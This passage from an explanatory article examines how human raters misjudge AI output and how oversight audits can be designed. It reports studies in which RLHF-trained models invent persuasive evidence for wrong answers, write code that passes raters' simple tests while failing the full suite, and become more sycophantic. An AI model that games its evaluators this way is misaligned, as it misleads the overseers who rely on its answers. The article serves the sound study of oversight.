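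The table also could not support Pan and colleagues' claim that the noise is instance-dependent, because confident learning assumes one noise matrix for all items. In their experiments, they treated the three datasets with low figures as nearly clean and flipped labels at set rates for each class, for example 20% of positive and 20% of negative labels.

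## What known answers show about human raters

Most comparisons of chatbot answers have no known correct verdict, so nobody can count the raters' mistakes. But researchers can check whether a program passes a set of tests, and careful readers can agree on what a story says. When people judge AI output on tasks like these, researchers can see whether the errors are random, vary from item to item, or fall on the same items for everyone. They can also see how the errors change when the model changes, which they can't learn from a fixed dataset.

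### Answers trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judged a model's output before and after RLHF. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own inputs. For the questions, the correct answers came from three to five readers with no time limit. For the programs, they came from an average of 34 tests per problem.

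For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from the public website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
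|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but people approved more of its answers. The raters' overall error rates are somewhat inflated because a "not sure" about a correct output counted as wrong. This does not affect the share of wrong outputs they approved. Raters were as diligent with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes for both and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, and some of its programs passed every test a student wrote while failing most of the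 full test set.

These results rule out class-dependent noise. If raters approved every wrong output with the same probability, replacing one set of wrong outputs with another could not raise the approval rate from 41% to 65%. With roughly 100 wrong outputs from each version, this rise is about 3.5 standard errors.

The errors on programs also violate conditional independence. Two students' judgements of a program correlated at 0.63, while a student's judgement correlated with the correct answer at 0.49. If students erred independently given the correct answer, the correlation between their judgements would be the product of their correlations with it, 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. An analyst who lacked the full tests and assumed conditional independence would take the square root of 0.63 and conclude that a student's judgement correlated with the correct answer at 0.79.

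Part of the excess agreement arises because some programs are harder to judge than others. But the students also shared a habit of judging programs by simple cases. Their judgements depended more on whether a program passed the two simplest tests (0.59) than on whether it was correct. If a program works on small inputs but fails on large ones, most people who try only small inputs will wrongly judge it correct.

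### Was the training realistic?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the reward models never saw the passages. The language model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way learns to be persuasive because it can hardly learn to answer correctly.

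Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with full passages, a newer base model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. When they gave the newer model shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. The missing text therefore does not fully explain the original result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the other two settings or the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, to imitate raters who lack the time to check everything.

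The criticism of the training is convincing, so the study is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, or that the effect would be as large. But it is still good evidence about people, because the same pool of raters judged both versions under the same conditions and made more errors with one of them. Wen and colleagues also trained a version directly on correctness. Its answers improved, and the share of wrong answers that people approved rose far less than with the approval-based rewards.

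### Error rates that expire

A shift like this can happen without an adversary or any change in the raters. In the looks-good example, raters approve 34% of bad answers because only a fifth of them look good. If training makes every answer look good without making any of them better, the same raters will approve 90% of the bad ones. They react to any given answer as they did before, but the model now produces different answers.

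A developer who relied on the error rates from before training would overestimate how many answers are good after it. Before training, raters approved 90% of good answers, 34% of bad ones and 62% overall, which correctly implies that half the answers were good. After training, they approve 90% overall. With the old rates, this implies that (0.90 − 0.34)/(0.90 − 0.34) = 100% of the answers are good, when half are still bad.

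Training a model to win raters' approval pushes it toward answers that they rate above their actual quality, so the average error rate gradually rises unless giving better answers is an easier way to win approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in preference data distorts the reward and then the model's behavior. The error rate therefore depends on both the raters and the model, whereas earlier sections treated item-dependent errors as a fixed property of the dataset. Developers have to measure it again on new output after each round of training.

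*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, while weasel words, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common in a marketplace benchmark. This shows that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but a satisfaction rating is not a judgement of correctness, so it gives no error rate.

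The error rate can also change with the model's ability. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite an earlier experiment in which an AI adviser argued for an answer that was correct half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so got more questions wrong.

### People who oversee AI assistants and agents

Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants knew that the model was usually right, and could discuss each question with it. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

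A rater who always accepted the model's answer would be right 75% of the time. All raters who did this would make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them would provide no more information than one. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the assistant were right less often. Perhaps they asked more about questions they found hard. But the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know the answer and defer to the AI otherwise. If they used that strategy, their advantage over the AI alone would shrink as models learn more of what people know.

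People who supervise coding agents are more likely to miss a fault when it is less visible. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that wrote correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while highly confident. Because they relied on the same cue, adding more such overseers would probably not help much.

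In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, some said they checked less once a system had proved reliable. If people do this, tests with many planted faults may underestimate how often they miss rare ones, because frequent faults keep them alert.

Confidence is a poor substitute for known answers in other settings too. In three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in an agent's work. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

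A task's design can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. When they had to supply a correction for every label they rejected, they let more wrong labels stand and changed fewer correct ones. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. People who liked AI less were more accurate, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A noise matrix from such a study therefore reflects the task design and the reviewers as well as the items.

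Raters who hold the same beliefs may make the same mistakes, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited some people with mainstream views of COVID-19 and some with skeptical views. After a debate between two AI systems, they judged 70.1% of claims correctly.

Guessing can look like shared error. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read transcripts and judged whether an AI had followed instructions about how to work, had followed them partly, or had only claimed to. The majority recognized none of the 15 compliant responses. But if a majority means at least six of ten, the majority of a group guessing among the three options would also recognize none of them about 30% of the time. The volunteers' agreement was only slightly better than chance, which fits guessing better than a strong common bias.

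### When the known answer may be wrong

An implausibly high error rate can mean that the "true" answers are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares human judgements with a programmed reward for a simulated robot hand that has to turn a pen to a target position. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. Their choices contradicted the reward in 60% of cases for clips of human demonstrations, and in 55% for clips of a program that imitated the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues describe the human labels as exceptionally noisy.

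Carelessness alone cannot raise an error rate above one half, because even coin tosses would agree with the reward half the time. A rate clearly above that would mean people tend to prefer what the reward penalizes. It seems more likely that they were judging something else, such as whether the hand moved smoothly, than that they consistently misread the movement.

The data are too few to establish that the rate is above 50%. Each dataset appears to contain 100 comparisons, so the 95% margins are about 10 points, and both results are consistent, or very nearly consistent, with a rate of 50%. Pooling the two gives 57.5%, with a margin of 7 points.

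The 60% contradiction rate also depends on how ties are treated. *Preference Transformer* (2023), the source of the comparisons, describes a neutral option for pairs that a rater cannot decide. If 20 of 100 choices were neutral and counted as contradictions, random choices on the other 80 would add about 40 more, which would produce the 60%. Both items in a pair can also have the same reward. Yang and colleagues call the reward sparse, which would make such ties common, whereas *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) describes it as dense, with bonuses for intermediate steps.

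*Preference Transformer* gives other reasons to doubt programmed rewards. Its raters were the researchers, who knew robotics well, and they often disagreed with the reward in tasks with other robots. In one pair of clips, the reward was higher for an ant-like robot that was closer to its goal but had flipped over, and the human rater chose the other clip. With the paper's own method, robots that learned from human choices scored about as well as robots that learned from choices computed from the reward (49 against 50 on average in mazes, and 84 against 80 in walking and hopping tasks). The scores were based on the same programmed reward, so if most of the disagreements had been human errors, the robots that learned from human choices would probably have scored worse. With simpler methods, using human choices did lower scores more.

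*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) defends the programmed reward as a fair proxy because the raters' instructions named similar goals, such as speed and stability for the hopping robot. But people can follow those instructions and still penalize a stumble more heavily than the formula does. For the pen task, a few dozen pairs in which only one clip ends with the pen in the right position would help show whether raters understand the goal. If they choose that clip nearly every time, they do, and the disagreements come from something else that they value or that the reward omits.

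### How many trusted labels a diagnosis needs

Suppose that an expert's labels really are correct and that the expert checks a random sample. The size of the sample depends on the question:

| Purpose | Calculation | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Place a 10% error rate within 2 points, with 95% confidence | 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9/0.02² | about 860 |
| Tell a 10% error rate from 20% in another group, with 80% power | (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.1² | about 200 per group |
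| Have a 95% chance of meeting a fault that affects one item in 1,000 | ln 0.05/ln 0.999 | about 3,000 |

The 860 labels give a single error rate. A noise matrix requires that many for each true class. If a fifth of the comments on a website are toxic, estimating a 10% miss rate to within 2 points takes about 4,300 random comments, of which about 860 will be toxic. Testing for item-dependent noise requires enough labels in every group of items, so at 200 labels per group, the 50 clusters in the CIFAR-10N test would need 10,000.

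Strongly shared errors are easier to detect, as long as two raters have labeled every item in the audit. If each rater is wrong on 10% of 860 items, both should be wrong on about 9 items if their errors are independent, and on about 32 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

The 3,000 labels are enough only if the expert recognizes the fault every time it appears. If the expert notices it only half the time, the audit needs 6,000. Even if an audit of that size finds nothing, one item in 1,000 could still have the fault. In a system that answers a million questions a day, that could be 1,000 faults a day.

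Random selection protects against an adversary who tries to guess which items the auditors will check. It offers little protection against rare errors, since an audit of 3,000 items will miss a fault that affects one item in 100,000 97% of the time. It also does nothing about errors in the parts of an item that auditors never examine. An auditor who tries five simple inputs will approve many of the faulty programs from the study by Wen and colleagues, and checking 10,000 programs in the same way won't change that. Training for approval tends to shift errors into these unexamined parts, because errors that raters can see reduce the model's reward.

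### Combining trusted and noisy labels

Noisy labels can make a small number of trusted ones go further. Doctors often have a cheap test for everyone and a definitive one, such as a biopsy, mainly for patients whose cheap test was positive. The literature on diagnostic tests calls this partial verification. The moderators from the first section flagged 2,200 of 10,000 comments. Suppose that experts check a tenth of the flagged comments and a hundredth of the others, and that the results match the averages:

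| | Checked | Found toxic | Found harmless | Estimated toxic in total | Estimated harmless in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 220 | 140 | 80 | 1,400 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 78 | 6 | 72 | 600 | 7,200 |

Among the checked comments, the moderators missed only 6 of 146 toxic comments (4%) but flagged 80 of 152 harmless ones (53%). Both percentages are far from the moderators' true error rates, because the experts checked flagged comments ten times as often as unflagged ones. Multiplying the counts of flagged comments by 10 and those of unflagged comments by 100 gives the true rates, 30% and 10%. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction of this kind in 1983.

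The correction works whatever the pattern of the moderators' errors, as long as the experts choose comments at random within each row. If they checked unflagged comments only after a complaint, they would probably find too many toxic ones and overestimate the miss rate. Because the estimate relies on only 6 toxic comments among the 78, chance alone could put the total number of missed comments anywhere from about 140 to 1,060, and the miss rate between 9% and 43%. To estimate how many comments are toxic, the experts should spend about two thirds of their checks on unflagged comments, not a quarter. The experts who checked ImageNet labels likewise found many errors among images that confident learning had not flagged.

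Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses cheap predictions of any kind, including labels from AI models. To estimate an average, it adds a correction to the noisy one:

estimate = average noisy label over all items + average of (trusted label − noisy label) over the trusted sample.

The moderators flag 22% of all comments. In a random trusted sample of 500, they miss, on average, toxic comments that make up 6% of the sample and wrongly flag another 8%. The correction is 6 − 8 = −2 points, so the estimate is 20%, which is correct.

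The simple formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points, barely better than the 1.8 points from the 500 trusted labels alone, because the moderators mislabel 14% of comments. A refined version gives noisy labels less weight when they are less informative. With the best weight, 0.56 in this example, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, as if the experts had checked about 750 comments. If the moderators mislabeled only 4% of comments, even the simple formula would give an estimate as precise as one from about 2,000 trusted labels alone.

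This estimate is also right on average however the noise arises, even if raters share errors or an adversary chose them. It relies on the random trusted sample instead of the conditional independence or anchor points that methods in earlier sections needed. But it estimates only totals and averages, not which individual labels are wrong. It also applies only to the population the experts sampled, so the developer needs new trusted labels after another round of training.

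### Fallible experts and uncheckable tasks

Suppose raters mislabel 10% of items and experts mislabel 5%. If their errors are independent, the two groups disagree on 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14% of items. They disagree on only 5% if the raters make every mistake that the experts make, and on 15% if they never mislabel the same item. An audit that treats the experts as correct could therefore report any error rate from 5% to 15%, and a larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

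Much of the "ground truth" in studies of oversight is human judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The reference labels came from other human raters, whom the paper describes as high quality. The scoring also counted "disputed" and "unsupported" as inaccurate, so a rater who chose either label out of caution could be marked wrong because of the scoring rule.

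AI can also influence the reference labels. For *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, first on their own and then with an AI's scores visible. A researcher decided on the correct scores after reading material that included the AI's comments. If the AI persuaded both the experts and this researcher, its mistakes would count as correct. The paper therefore also uses an average of the experts' unaided ratings, excluding the highest and lowest. This removes the AI's influence but keeps any error that most of the experts share.

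The researchers also changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points to see whether the experts would notice. Planted errors like these provide something close to a known answer for tasks that don't have one. But they may be easier to spot than natural errors, particularly since the researchers left out cases where the experts' consensus was unclear.

Results from checkable tasks may not carry over to uncheckable ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) divided preference comparisons into objective ones, mostly about facts, mathematics and code, and subjective ones. Help from a language model raised people's agreement with earlier human labels from 81% to 87% on the objective comparisons, but only from 76% to 77% on the subjective ones. Results can differ even between related topics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy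 rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. On related subtopics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this second rise as transfer, but with a p-value of 1.0 the data provide no evidence for it.

The causes of error can also differ. A reader with three minutes may overlook a sentence they would have found with ten more, but extra time does not help someone judge a proof they cannot follow. Using checkable tasks to represent all tasks is a form of partial verification in which the checked items are not a random sample. If raters err on 10% of checkable tasks, and these make up 70% of the total, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

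Researchers can study part of the gap with "sandwiching" experiments, in which people judge answers to questions that are too hard for them but not for experts. By varying the difficulty, researchers can see how the raters' errors change as the questions move beyond their knowledge. To extend the trend to questions that even experts cannot answer, researchers must assume that it continues, and they cannot test that assumption with expert labels.
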